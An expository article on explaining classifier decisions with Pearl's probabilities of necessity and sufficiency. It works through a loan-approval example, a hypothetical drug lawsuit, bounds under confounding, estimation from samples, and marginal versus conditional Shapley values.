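# Necessary and sufficient causes in explanations of classifier decisions, and what training data can say about them

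## Causes within the model, causes in the world, and how both are written down

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "reject" for loan applications or "tumour" and "no tumour" for scans. Its inputs are features, which are recorded facts about a case such as income or savings. Most classifiers today are built with machine learning. A developer gathers training data, a table in which each row holds a past case's features and its label (the answer that turned out to be right, such as that the borrower repaid), and an algorithm fits the program to the table. The program is often too complicated for a person to follow, and many researchers work on explaining its decisions. Some explanations describe a feature as necessary for a decision, meaning that the decision would have differed without it. Others describe a feature as sufficient,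 meaning that its presence would have produced the decision.

A rejected loan applicant may ask which of her inputs made the program turn her down, and what she could change in her life to be approved. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) treats these as separate problems. An answer to the first is a profile, a set of inputs with which the program would have approved her. An answer to the second is a set of actions that would give her such a profile.

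An example in *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows how the answers can differ. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The classifier adds her salary to five times her bank balance and approves her if the sum reaches $225,000. Her sum is $200,000, so the bank rejects her. The nearest profiles that reach the threshold have either a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. But suppose that people like her save 30 per cent of what they earn. A rise to $85,000 then also adds $3,000 to her balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. If she relied on the $100,000 figure, she would seek a rise of $25,000 when $10,000 would be enough.

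Such advice can also fail outright. In another of their examples, an agricultural team wants a larger rice harvest, and a model predicts one for a field at a higher altitude. If every 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about one degree, moving uphill also changes the temperature, which is another of the model's inputs, and the predicted harvest may not improve at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the explanation is guaranteed to work, in general, only if the features a person changes don't affect her other features. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes this distinction between explanation and advice as a key development in the literature on credit decisions.

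An input is a cause within the model if changing it alone alters the classifier's output while the analyst holds or sets the other inputs. A fact about a person or thing is a cause in the world if changing it would alter the decision, including through its effects on other features. In the example above, salary is a cause in both senses. An extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the sum within the model but $2.50 in the world, because 30 cents of it end up in the bank and count five times.

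Anyone who can run the model can look for causes within it by changing inputs and watching the output. Looking for causes in the world requires knowing how a person's circumstances affect one another. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues say this is why explanations are easier to produce than recommendations.

People easily confuse causes within the model with causes in the world. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that explanation tools by default explain the model and not the world, but that words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage users to read the explanations as claims about the world. If a tool highlights age in a loan decision, age may affect creditworthiness, stand in for some other variable, or reflect bias in past lending, and the highlighting doesn't show which. This is a position paper, and its criticism is more about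 how people read explanations than about the explanations themselves. A correct account of the program is still a good answer to the applicant's first question.

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between causes within the model and causes in the world. They built small artificial worlds with known equations, trained a predictor on data from each, and scored the features with SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. In one world, a first feature caused a second, which caused the outcome. The first feature got a low score because the second already carried all its information about the outcome, yet changing the first would have moved the outcome a good deal. In another world, the outcome caused the feature, which got a high score even though changing it would not have affected the outcome.

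### The loan example and its two stories

Researchers write down causes in the world with a structural causal model. As Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it, the model has four parts:

- a set U of background factors, which lie outside the model and which nobody observes;
- a set V of variables that the model accounts for;
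- for each variable in V, a function that gives its value from its direct causes and its background factors;
- a probability distribution over U.

A causal graph is a diagram of the same model, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. It leaves out the equations, so it shows that savings depend on a job but not how. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. Adding a variable between two others can turn a direct cause into an indirect one.

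In this example, a bank uses a classifier to approve or reject applicants. Four variables describe each case, and each is either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). T is whether the applicant took a training course, J is whether they have a steady job, S is whether they have high savings, and Y is whether the classifier approves them. The classifier approves an applicant exactly when S=1 and does not use T or J.

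Two stories could connect the course, the job and the savings. In story A, employers send their staff on the course and a steady wage lets people save, so one arrow runs from J to T and another from J to S. In story B, the course leads to the job, and the job leads to savings. In both stories, an arrow also runs from S to Y.

- Story A: T ← J → S → Y
- Story B: T → J → S → Y

The numbers are the same in both. Half of all applicants have taken the course and half have a steady job, so P(T=1) = P(J=1) = 0.5. J equals T with probability 0.8, meaning that 80 per cent of applicants have both the course and the job or have neither. S equals J with probability 0.8, whether or not the applicant took the course. So half of all applicants have high savings, and the bank approves half of all applicants.

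Story A can be written as the equations J = f(U_J), T = g(J, U_T), S = h(J, U_S) and Y = S. Here U_J, U_T and U_S are independent background factors: luck, health, family money and whatever else sets one applicant apart. Story B has T = f(U_T), J = g(T, U_J), S = h(J, U_S) and Y = S. The equation Y = S describes the bank's program, so anyone with access can check it by running the program. The other equations describe people, so checking them requires evidence about people. The probability 0.8 does not determine these equations, because it describes groups of applicants and more than one function would produce it.

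An intervention, written do(x), sets a variable to a value from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. It replaces the variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes the arrows pointing into the variable, so the intervention's effects can travel only along the arrows leading out.

The intervention do(T=1) sends an applicant on the course whatever her circumstances. In story A this erases the arrow from J to T, and no arrow leads out of T, so her job, her savings and the bank's decision stay as they were. In story B the arrow from T to J remains, so the course may lead to a job, the job may lead to savings, and the savings would lead to approval.

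In both stories, the answer to the applicant's first question is that her savings were low. S is the only cause within the model, so changing the value of T in her file would not change the decision. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), a study that used a model of loan default, makes the general point that intervening on a feature the model does not use has no effect on its output. Her second question has a different answer in each story. The causes in the world are the job and the savings in story A, and the course, the job and the savings in story B. In story A, taking the course would not help a rejected applicant get the loan.

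### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about causes into three levels. The first, association or "seeing", covers questions such as how likely approval is among applicants who took the course. This is written P(Y=1 | T=1), and a table of past cases is enough to answer it. The second, intervention or "doing", covers questions such as how likely approval would be if the bank sent everybody on the course, written P(Y=1 | do(T=1)). The third, counterfactuals or "imagining", covers questions such as whether the bank would have approved a particular rejected applicant who skipped the course if she had taken it. A counterfactual Y_x is the value that Y would have taken for the same case had X been x, so the probability that the bank would have approved her is P(Y_{T=1}=1 | T=0,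 Y=0).

*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a barometer on an espresso machine to show the difference between observing a variable and intervening on it. A low reading is good evidence of low pressure in the boiler, but forcing the needle to zero does not change the pressure.

The gap between observing and intervening can even reverse a conclusion. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which they stipulate every equation. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients, and none of the others, have high blood pressure, and doctors give a certain drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who do not, so the records alone suggest that the drug helps. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25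 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to no one, 40 per cent would. The drug does harm on average, and it looks good in the records because it goes mostly to people who were likely to survive anyway. At the level of imagining, the model implies that about 2 per cent of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived had they taken it.

Confounding, in which a common cause of two variables makes them vary together beyond any effect of one on the other, misleads the reader of those records. In the medical case, the common cause is resistance. In story A, it is the steady job, which leads people both to take the course and to save, so the bank approves people who took the course more often than people who did not, even though the course does not affect its decisions.

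A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that does not come from the feature causing the label, and it may not hold in other settings. Confounding often produces such links in training data. Kaddour and colleagues cite ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where pictures of birds tend to include trees and branches because that is where birds sit. Classifiers trained on it use the branches as well as the bird, and are more likely to misclassify the same object against another background. Kaddour and colleagues remark that this is to be expected of a program built to predict, because the branches do help prediction within the training data.

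Counterfactuals need more than the other two levels do, because they concern one case whose outcome is already known. Calculating one with a full structural causal model takes three steps, which can be done by hand for the salary example.

1. Infer the background factors from what happened. The balance follows the equation balance = 0.3 × salary + U. The applicant has $25,000, and 30 per cent of her salary is $22,500, so her U is $2,500.
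2. Change the equation. Replace whatever determined her salary with salary = 85,000.
3. Recompute everything downstream, with her own U. Her balance becomes 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her sum reaches the threshold.

The first step separates imagining from doing. To answer a question about doing, we average over the background factors of the whole population, while for a counterfactual we keep only those that fit the case at hand. In the salary example only one value fits, but often several do. In the loan example, an applicant with neither course nor job might have found work after the course or might have stayed unemployed anyway. The first step then gives a probability for each possibility, and the answer to the counterfactual is also a probability.

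Pearl holds that information from a lower level cannot answer a question at a higher one. We cannot learn from sales records alone what would happen if a shop doubled its prices, and no experiment can show how the patients it treated would have fared untreated. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise write that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. The loan example shows this, since stories A and B produce identical data.

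### Necessary and sufficient

In logic, A is necessary for B if B cannot be true without A, and sufficient for B if B is true whenever A is, whether or not A causes B. Lightning never comes without thunder, so thunder is in this sense necessary for lightning, even though the lightning causes the thunder. In everyday speech, "necessary" and "sufficient" usually concern causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal models gives an example of each. A gas grill will not light unless the gas is on, but somebody must also press the igniter, so the gas is necessary but not sufficient. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a window at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it, Suzy's throw is sufficient but not necessary.

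In the everyday sense, one event is necessary for another if the second would not have occurred without the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a family of theories that explain causal claims through such counterfactuals, and adds that decades of debate have cast doubt on every simple version. One difficulty is that Suzy's throw helped break the window, even though the window would have broken without it. A structural causal model lets us calculate counterfactuals. When the background factors are uncertain, it gives them probabilities. Three of these measure how likely a cause is to be necessary (the probability of necessity, or PN), sufficient (the probability of sufficiency, or PS) or both at once (PNS).

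## How the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are defined and estimated

Pearl defined the three quantities in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). Tian and Pearl (2000), in a sequel with the same main title, restate the definitions and work out how much we can learn about the quantities from data.

In both papers, the cause X and the outcome Y are each either present or absent. x means that the cause is present and x' that it is absent, and y and y' mean the same for the outcome. Subscripts mark counterfactuals as before, so y'_{x'} means that the outcome would be absent had the cause been absent.

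- PN = P(y'_{x'} | x, y): given that the cause and the outcome both occurred, the probability that the outcome would have been absent without the cause.
- PS = P(y_x | x', y'): given that neither occurred, the probability that the cause would have produced the outcome.
- PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'}): the probability, over all cases, that the outcome occurs with the cause and does not occur without it.

In the loan example, the cause is taking the training course and the outcome is approval. PN is the probability that an approved applicant who took the course would not have got the loan without it. PS is the probability that a rejected applicant who skipped the course would have got the loan by taking it. PNS is the share of all applicants who would get the loan with the course but not without it. Tian and Pearl restrict PS to cases that lack both the cause and the outcome because producing an outcome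 means bringing it about where it was absent.

An identity connects the three:

PNS = P(x, y) × PN + P(x', y') × PS

Applicants who would get the loan only with the course are approved if they took it and rejected if they did not. PN is the share of these applicants among approved applicants who took the course, and PS is their share among rejected applicants who did not take it. The identity weights each share by the size of its group and adds the results.

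Pearl holds that PN suits questions about a single past event and PS suits questions about what a type of event tends to do. A court that knows the defendant acted and the plaintiff was harmed needs PN, because it wants to know whether the harm would have happened anyway. A health official who wonders how dangerous an exposure would be to healthy people needs PS. Pearl gives an example of how each measure can mislead when used alone. A shot from 1,000 metres nearly always misses, so its PS is low, but if it kills somebody, the shooter is plainly to blame. Oxygen has a high PN for a house fire, since there would have been no fire without it, but nobody would accept it as the explanation. He concludes that a good explanation has to take account of both measures.

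Records and experiments don't directly give any of these probabilities, because each one depends on two outcomes for the same person, who either takes the course or does not. Some critics have objected that a joint probability for the two outcomes is meaningless. Pearl answers that a structural causal model computes both outcomes from the same background factors, once with X set to 1 and once with X set to 0, so the distribution over those factors also determines the joint probability. Even so, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The bank's program is an exception, because an analyst can run it twice on the same file.

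### Four kinds of applicant

Suppose the course and approval are not confounded, as in story B. Tian and Pearl call this assumption exogeneity. It means that the outcome has the same probability under do(x) as among the cases observed with x, and likewise for x'. Of the applicants who took the course, 80 per cent have a steady job, so the share with high savings is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Hence P(Y=1 | T=1) = 0.68, and the same reasoning gives P(Y=1 | T=0) = 0.32.

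Every applicant belongs to one of four kinds:

- those who get the loan either way;
- those who get it only with the course;
- those who get it only without the course;
- those who never get it.

PNS is the share who get the loan only with the course. We can't tell which kind a particular applicant is, but the two approval rates restrict the shares. Call the share who get the loan either way a. The share who get it only with the course must be 0.68 − a, the share who get it only without the course must be 0.32 − a, and that leaves a for those who never get it. No share can be negative, so a lies between 0 and 0.32, and PNS lies between 0.36 and 0.68. In general, under exogeneity,

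max(0, P(y|x) − P(y|x')) ≤ PNS ≤ min(P(y|x), P(y'|x'))

Dividing these bounds by P(y|x) gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by P(y'|x') gives the bounds on PS. Both divisors are 0.68 here, so PN and PS each lie between 0.53 and 1.

The difference between the approval rates, 0.36, is the average effect of the course. It equals the share who gain from the course minus the share who lose by it, so gains and losses can cancel out. Maringgele (2025), in *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, imagines a school programme with an average effect of about zero, where the bounds might still show that between 12 and 23 per cent of the students benefited. A similar share must then have done worse because of the programme.

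Knowing the causal graph doesn't narrow the range in the loan example. In one version of story B, 60 per cent of people would have a job only if they took the course, and the course never prevents anyone from having a job. Similarly, 60 per cent would have high savings only if they had a job, and a job never prevents anyone from having high savings. PNS is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In another version, 80 per cent would have a job only with the course and the remaining 20 per cent only without it, and savings depend on the job in the same proportions. PNS is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two versions produce the same table of applicants and the same results in any experiment on the course, yet PN is 0.53 in the first and 1 in the second. Pearl lists this dependence on the exact equations as an obstacle separate from confounding.

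One way round it is to assume monotonicity, which means that the cause never prevents the outcome in any case. Here it means that nobody gets the loan only without the course. That share was 0.32 − a, so a must be 0.32, and PNS is exactly 0.36. Under exogeneity and monotonicity together, the formulas are:

- PNS = P(y|x) − P(y|x')
- PN = (P(y|x) − P(y|x')) / P(y|x)
- PS = (P(y|x) − P(y|x')) / P(y'|x')

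For the course, PN and PS are both 0.53. Under the two assumptions, the three quantities are identifiable, meaning we can compute them exactly from the available kind of data. LEWIS, a system that explains classifiers' decisions, uses formulas of this kind. But either assumption can fail. An applicant who gave up paid shifts to attend the course might have less in the bank as a result, which would violate monotonicity. Exogeneity fails in story A because of the steady job, and the formulas still give 0.53 there, although the true PN is zero.

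### Bounds when confounding is possible

With confounding, the mix of the four kinds may differ between people who took the course and people who did not. Tian and Pearl therefore work with eight unknown shares, one for each kind within each group. Observational data give some equations for these shares. For example, the approved applicants who took the course are the members of that group who get the loan either way or only with the course. An experiment gives other equations, because the approval rate when everybody takes the course is the total share of those same two kinds across both groups.

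All these equations are linear, and each quantity of interest is a sum of unknowns, divided in the case of PN and PS by a known number. Finding the largest and smallest values of such a sum is a linear program, a standard type of problem. The equations, together with the rule that no share is negative, confine the unknowns to a region with flat sides, and the extreme values always occur at its corners. Tian and Pearl used a program by Alexander Balke that works through the corners of an equivalent problem in symbols, so that it returns formulas instead of numbers. With both kinds of data and no assumptions, the results are:

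- max(0, (P(y) − P(y_{x'})) / P(x,y)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (P(y'_{x'}) − P(x',y')) / P(x,y))
- max(0, (P(y_x) − P(y)) / P(x',y')) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, (P(y_x) − P(x,y)) / P(x',y'))
- PNS is at least the largest of 0, P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}), P(y) − P(y_{x'}) and P(y_x) − P(y)
- PNS is at most the smallest of P(y_x), P(y'_{x'}), P(x,y) + P(x',y') and P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}) + P(x,y') + P(x',y)

These bounds are sharp, meaning that for any value inside them, some causal model fits the data and has that value. Only more data or more assumptions could narrow them. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal graph to narrow them, and notes that Li and Pearl proved the formulas in 2019.

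The next table, adapted from one by Tian and Pearl, shows what we can learn about PN from each combination of assumptions and data. The excess risk ratio is the formula for PN given above, (P(y|x) − P(y|x')) / P(y|x).

| Assumptions | Experiment only | Observational data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogeneity and monotonicity | Excess risk ratio | Excess risk ratio | Excess risk ratio |
| Exogeneity only | Bounds | Bounds | Bounds |
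| Monotonicity only | Nothing (0 to 1) | Nothing (0 to 1) | Excess risk ratio plus a correction |
| Neither | Nothing (0 to 1) | Nothing (0 to 1) | Bounds |

If we can't assume exogeneity, neither experimental nor observational data alone can narrow PN. Observational data show how people with the cause fared, but not how they would have fared without it. An experiment shows how a random mix of people fares with and without the cause, but PN concerns people who have the cause outside the experiment, who may differ from that mix. PNS covers everybody, so an experiment alone can bound it, and adding monotonicity fixes it at P(y_x) − P(y_{x'}).

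The correction in the table is the amount that confounding adds to the excess risk ratio:

PN = (P(y|x) − P(y|x')) / P(y|x) + (P(y|x') − P(y_{x'})) / P(x,y)

The numerator of the correction is the difference between how often the outcome occurs among people who lack the cause and how often it would occur if everybody lacked it. Without confounding, the two rates are equal and the correction is zero. The denominator is the share of people with both the cause and the outcome. This share is often small, so a slight bias in the rates can produce a large error in PN.

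Epidemiologists often report the excess risk ratio, 1 − 1/RR, as the probability that an exposure caused a disease, where RR is the relative risk P(y|x) / P(y|x'). Tian and Pearl object that this ratio is purely statistical and equals PN only if both assumptions hold. With exogeneity alone, it is a lower bound on PN. Courts have often treated a relative risk above 2 as proof that an exposure was more likely than not the cause. This rule is safe if there is no confounding, because PN must then exceed one half. In the loan example, the relative risk for the course is 2.125, just above the threshold.

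A relative risk below 2 does not prove that PN is below 0.5. Zhang, Wang and Miao (2025), in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution*, give an example of a randomised experiment on two groups of equal size. In the first group, the outcome occurs in 40 per cent of people with the cause and 10 per cent of people without it. In the second, it occurs in 10 per cent of people with the cause and 80 per cent of people without it. Overall, the outcome occurs in 25 per cent of people with the cause and 45 per cent of people without it, so the relative risk is 5/9. But in the first group, at least 30 of the 40 per cent who had the outcome with the cause would not have had it without the cause. Because the groups are the same size, these people make up at least 15 of the 25 per cent overall, so PN is at least 0.6. Splitting people by a recorded characteristic either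 tightens the bounds on PN or leaves them unchanged, and here it raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.6.

### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl use a hypothetical lawsuit to show the value of combining experimental and observational data. A plaintiff sues a drug's manufacturer over the death of Mr A, who took the drug to relieve a symptom of his disease. The manufacturer cites an experiment in which 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The plaintiff replies that the experiment covers all patients, whereas Mr A chose the drug himself and died while using it. He cites an observational study in which 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who did not choose it. The manufacturer objects that such data may be badly biased and that claims about what would have happened are metaphysical.

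The two studies together support the plaintiff, although the excess risk ratio from the experiment alone, (0.016 − 0.014) / 0.016 = 0.125, seems to clear the manufacturer. According to the experiment, 14 patients in 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug. In the observational study, 28 of the 2,000 patients died without taking the drug, which is also 14 in 1,000. These patients account for every death that would occur without the drug, so none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it. The formula gives the same answer. P(y) is 30/2000 = 0.015 and P(x,y) is 2/2000 = 0.001, so PN is at least (0.015 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 1, which means that the drug killed Mr A.

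The observational data alone would have been even more misleading than the experiment. Their excess risk ratio is (0.002 − 0.028) / 0.002 = −13, which would suggest that the drug saved lives. Adding the correction, (0.028 − 0.014) / 0.001 = 14, gives 1. This is because terminally ill patients avoided the drug, so the people who took it would otherwise have lived.

A second hypothetical patient, Mr B, has the same disease, has survived without ever taking the drug, and wonders how risky it would be to start. The estimated risk is 0.2 per cent from the observational study and 1.6 per cent from the experiment, but neither figure fits him because he belongs to the group who went without the drug and lived. His risk is PS, which lies between (0.016 − 0.015) / 0.486 = 0.002 and (0.016 − 0.001) / 0.486 = 0.031, so it could be as high as 3.1 per cent, almost twice the experimental figure. If the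 drug never prevents a death, monotonicity holds and his risk is 0.2 per cent. Tian and Pearl add that a trial could measure this risk directly by giving the drug to a random sample of people like him.

Using PS to plan an action also assumes that a person's background factors stay the same between the observation and the action. Tian and Pearl find this reasonable for machines and for patients' genes, but less so in economics, where outside conditions change quickly. This is a problem for loan applicants, because even if the course would have got someone a job last year, it might not next year.

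### Estimating the bounds from samples

Tian and Pearl say they contrived the lawsuit's numbers, and a small change in them would overturn the verdict. If 15 patients in the experiment's control group had died instead of 14, the lower bound on PN would be (0.015 − 0.015) / 0.001 = 0, and we could conclude nothing about Mr A from the data. A difference of one death in 1,000 could easily arise by chance.

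The lower bound is the largest of several expressions and the upper bound is the smallest of several others, which makes sampling error hard to handle. When two expressions are nearly equal, chance decides which is larger in a given sample. Picking the larger one tends to make the lower bound too high, and picking the smaller one tends to make the upper bound too low, so the range looks narrower than it is. *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two expressions tie, the estimate does not follow the usual bell curve and the standard bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, fails. The paper gives a method that still works and uses it to calculate how many experimental and observational cases a study needs for a chosen margin of error.

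Those numbers grow quickly if a lender wants separate figures for each age group in each region, for example. *Learning Probabilities of Causation with Mask-Augmented Data* (2025) cites a rule of thumb of about 300 experimental and 300 observational cases per subgroup. That paper and *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) propose training a model on the subgroups that have enough data and using it to predict the figures for the rest. This can work only if the subgroups with little data resemble the others in the ways that affect those figures.

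Monotonicity makes estimation much easier because there is a single number to estimate. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) derives estimators that are as precise as possible in large samples under monotonicity or an alternative independence assumption, but acknowledges that both may fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues simulated data that violated monotonicity and computed 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95 per cent of samples. The intervals that assumed monotonicity contained the true PN in at most one simulation in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues' own intervals, built from the bounds, contained it in at least 95 per cent.

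They then applied their method to a trial in which 236 surgical patients gargled with either licorice or sugar water to prevent a sore throat from a breathing tube. Here PN is the probability that a patient who used sugar water and got a sore throat would have avoided it with licorice. Ninety minutes after patients reached the recovery unit, the estimated lower bound was 0.71, or 0.73 when adjusted for characteristics such as body mass index, and the confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1. That interval is entirely above 0.5, so the choice of gargle was more likely than not responsible. At half an hour and at four hours, the intervals began at 0.30 and 0.42, so PN could have been below 0.5. Even a proper experiment with a large effect can therefore give only a rough estimate of PN.

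*The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) recovers the joint distribution of the two outcomes from several experiments by assuming that certain parameters are the same in each. Suppose that a trial of the course in one town raises approvals from 32 to 68 per cent, as in the loan example, and a trial in another town raises them from 52 to 73 per cent. Assume that two probabilities are the same in both towns: the probability that somebody who would not get the loan without the course gets it after taking the course, and the probability that somebody who would get it anyway still gets it after taking the course. Each town gives one equation, and the only solution is 0.6 for the first probability and 0.85 for the second. PNS in the first town is then 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.408 and PN is 0.6, without assuming monotonicity. The two trials cannot confirm that the probabilities are the same in both towns.

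### Outcomes on a scale, and outcomes left to chance

Many classifiers produce a score and approve anybody above a cut-off, and many causes vary in amount. Kawakami, Kuroki and Tian (2024), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous and Vector Variables*, handle such cases by choosing two levels of the cause and a threshold for the outcome. For example, PNS might be the probability that an applicant's score would fall below 600 after a ten-hour course but reach 600 after a forty-hour one. Their version of monotonicity allows the longer course to push some people over a threshold or drop some below it, but not both. Under this assumption, exogeneity and a technical condition on the range of outcomes, PNS is the share who score below 600 after the short course minus the share who do so after the long one, or zero if that difference is negative.

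With a single threshold of 600, somebody whose score would have risen from 599 to 600 counts as a success. Chaoge, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes*, therefore use two thresholds. They might ask how likely it is that an applicant who took the course and scored at least 650 would have scored below 600 without it. Monotonicity, the assumption that the course did not lower her score, now fixes the answer only if the thresholds are equal, because it doesn't specify how much the course raised her score. To narrow the bounds, they use a copula, a function that combines the separate distributions of two quantities into a joint one, with a setting for how strongly the two are associated. Data can't determine the setting, but an expert may be willing to assume that people who would score well without the course would tend to score well with it, and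 that assumption alone tightens the bounds considerably. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, avoid assuming monotonicity by simulating both outcomes in a fitted causal model, so their results depend on that model being right.

All of this work assumes that a person's background factors determine what would happen to her. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, drop this assumption and allow outcomes that depend partly on pure chance. They prove that the bounds that need no assumptions stay the same. But if only the cause and chance affect the outcome, with no hidden factors, the three quantities become identifiable without monotonicity: PN = P(y'|x'), PS = P(y|x), and PNS is their product. With the rates of the loan example, a course that affected approval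 directly in this way would have a PN of 0.68. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, define necessity and sufficiency as the same conditional probabilities that these formulas give for PN and PS.

Ordinary monotonicity fits such models badly, because it requires that, for every setting of the hidden factors, the outcome is either certain with the cause or impossible without it. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, that the cause does not lower the probability of the outcome in any setting. Under this condition, the old formulas give only the lower end of a range. With the loan figures, PN lies between 0.53 and 0.76, where ordinary monotonicity gave exactly 0.53. Mr B's risk was 0.2 per cent under ordinary monotonicity, but under the weaker condition it could be as high as 3.0 per cent, almost as high as with no assumption. His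 risk could be higher because his survival, if it was partly luck, is weaker evidence that he would survive again.

Watson and Beckers also relax exogeneity by degrees. They allow some confounding but assume that hidden factors shift each person's probability of receiving the cause by at most a chosen amount. They tested this on a model fitted to a trial of a job-search programme in Michigan, where the bounds without assumptions were almost useless for PN and PS. Limiting the shift to its true size in the model, about one percentage point, made the ranges about 40 per cent narrower. With real data, nobody knows the true size, and a limit that is too strict can produce a range that misses the right answer. The data can rule out some limits as too strict but can't confirm that a given limit is correct, so Watson and Beckers suggest reporting the bounds for a series of limits.

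## The view that querying the model is enough

The probability of necessity (PN) compares two outcomes for the same case, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) adapts Pearl's formula for it to explain classifiers. An analyst can observe both outcomes for a classifier by changing one entry in an applicant's file and rerunning the program, although nobody can observe both for a patient. Many researchers conclude that they can explain a classifier without learning any causal structure from the training data, because they are explaining the program and not the applicants.

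Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) state this view outright in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. They treat the trained program as the causal system and observe its responses to altered inputs directly. They then have to estimate only its average response, which takes enough altered inputs of the right kind. They limit the claim to programs that always return the same output for the same input.

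In the loan example, changing S in any file changes the decision, and changing T never does. So within the model, PN, PS and PNS are all 1 for high savings and all 0 for the course. These values are exact and don't rely on assuming exogeneity or monotonicity. They are the same in stories A and B, because the stories differ only in their equations for people, and the analyst runs only the bank's program.

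Querying the program answers the rejected applicant's question about the program, but not her question about what she could change in her life. In story B, the course's PN in the world is between 0.53 and 1, but querying the program gives 0. Querying also gives 0 in story A, where the true PN is 0, but only because it gives 0 for any input the program ignores. Querying also can't show whether an input the program does use has only a spurious link to repayment, a problem discussed in a later section.

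### The person and the file

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a causal argument for this view. It distinguishes a person's true features from the inputs the program receives. The two normally match, since a person's savings determine the savings entry in her file. In the causal graph, arrows run from each true feature to the matching input and from each input to the output. No arrows run between inputs, but the true features may affect one another in any way.

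Suppose an analyst now sets the savings entry to a chosen value. This cuts the arrow from the applicant's real savings to the entry. The other entries still come from the other true features, so they keep their usual values and their usual correlations with one another. If K is the set of inputs that the analyst fixes and R is the rest, the expected output is

E[Y | do(X_K = x_K)] = E[f(x_K, X_R)]

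where f is the program and the average on the right runs over the values of R in the whole population. The formula requires only one piece of causal knowledge, that the inputs cause the output.

Janzing and colleagues apply this result to Shapley values, which SHAP is based on. The calculation starts from the program's average output, then reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average.

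The analyst has to fill in the features that are still hidden. The marginal method, also called interventional, draws their values from the whole population. The conditional method draws them from people who share the features revealed so far. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with the conditional method but used the marginal one as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is itself the right quantity, because it matches the formula above.

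Their example is a program that returns its first input and ignores its second, in a population where the two inputs are always equal and are 1 in half of cases. For a case with both inputs at 1, the marginal method gives the ignored input a value of 0, while the conditional method gives it 1/4. If the analyst reveals the ignored input first, everyone who shares its value also has a first input of 1, so the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1.

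The loan example shows the same difference. For an approved applicant with the course, a job and high savings, the Shapley values are:

| Feature | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Course | 0 | 0.06 |
| Job | 0 | 0.12 |
| Savings | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The course gets 0.06 because revealing it first raises the expected approval rate from 0.5 to 0.68, and it comes first in a third of the orders. Revealing it later adds nothing to what the job or the savings already show. The conditional values depend only on the table of applicants, so they are the same in both stories. The course therefore gets 0.06 even in story A, where it makes no difference either in the file or in the applicant's life.

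Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, explains where such credit comes from. He calculates causal Shapley values, which follow a stated causal direction (see the next section), for two correlated features. He does this once with the first feature causing the second and once with the reverse, and the average of the two results is exactly the conditional Shapley value. In effect, the conditional method treats every correlation as causation, half in each direction.

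Janzing and colleagues also tested both methods on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor data. They defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal method came closer to this on both datasets, which was to be expected because the marginal Shapley value of a linear model equals that quantity by definition. The test therefore measures how much the methods differ but can't establish which is right.

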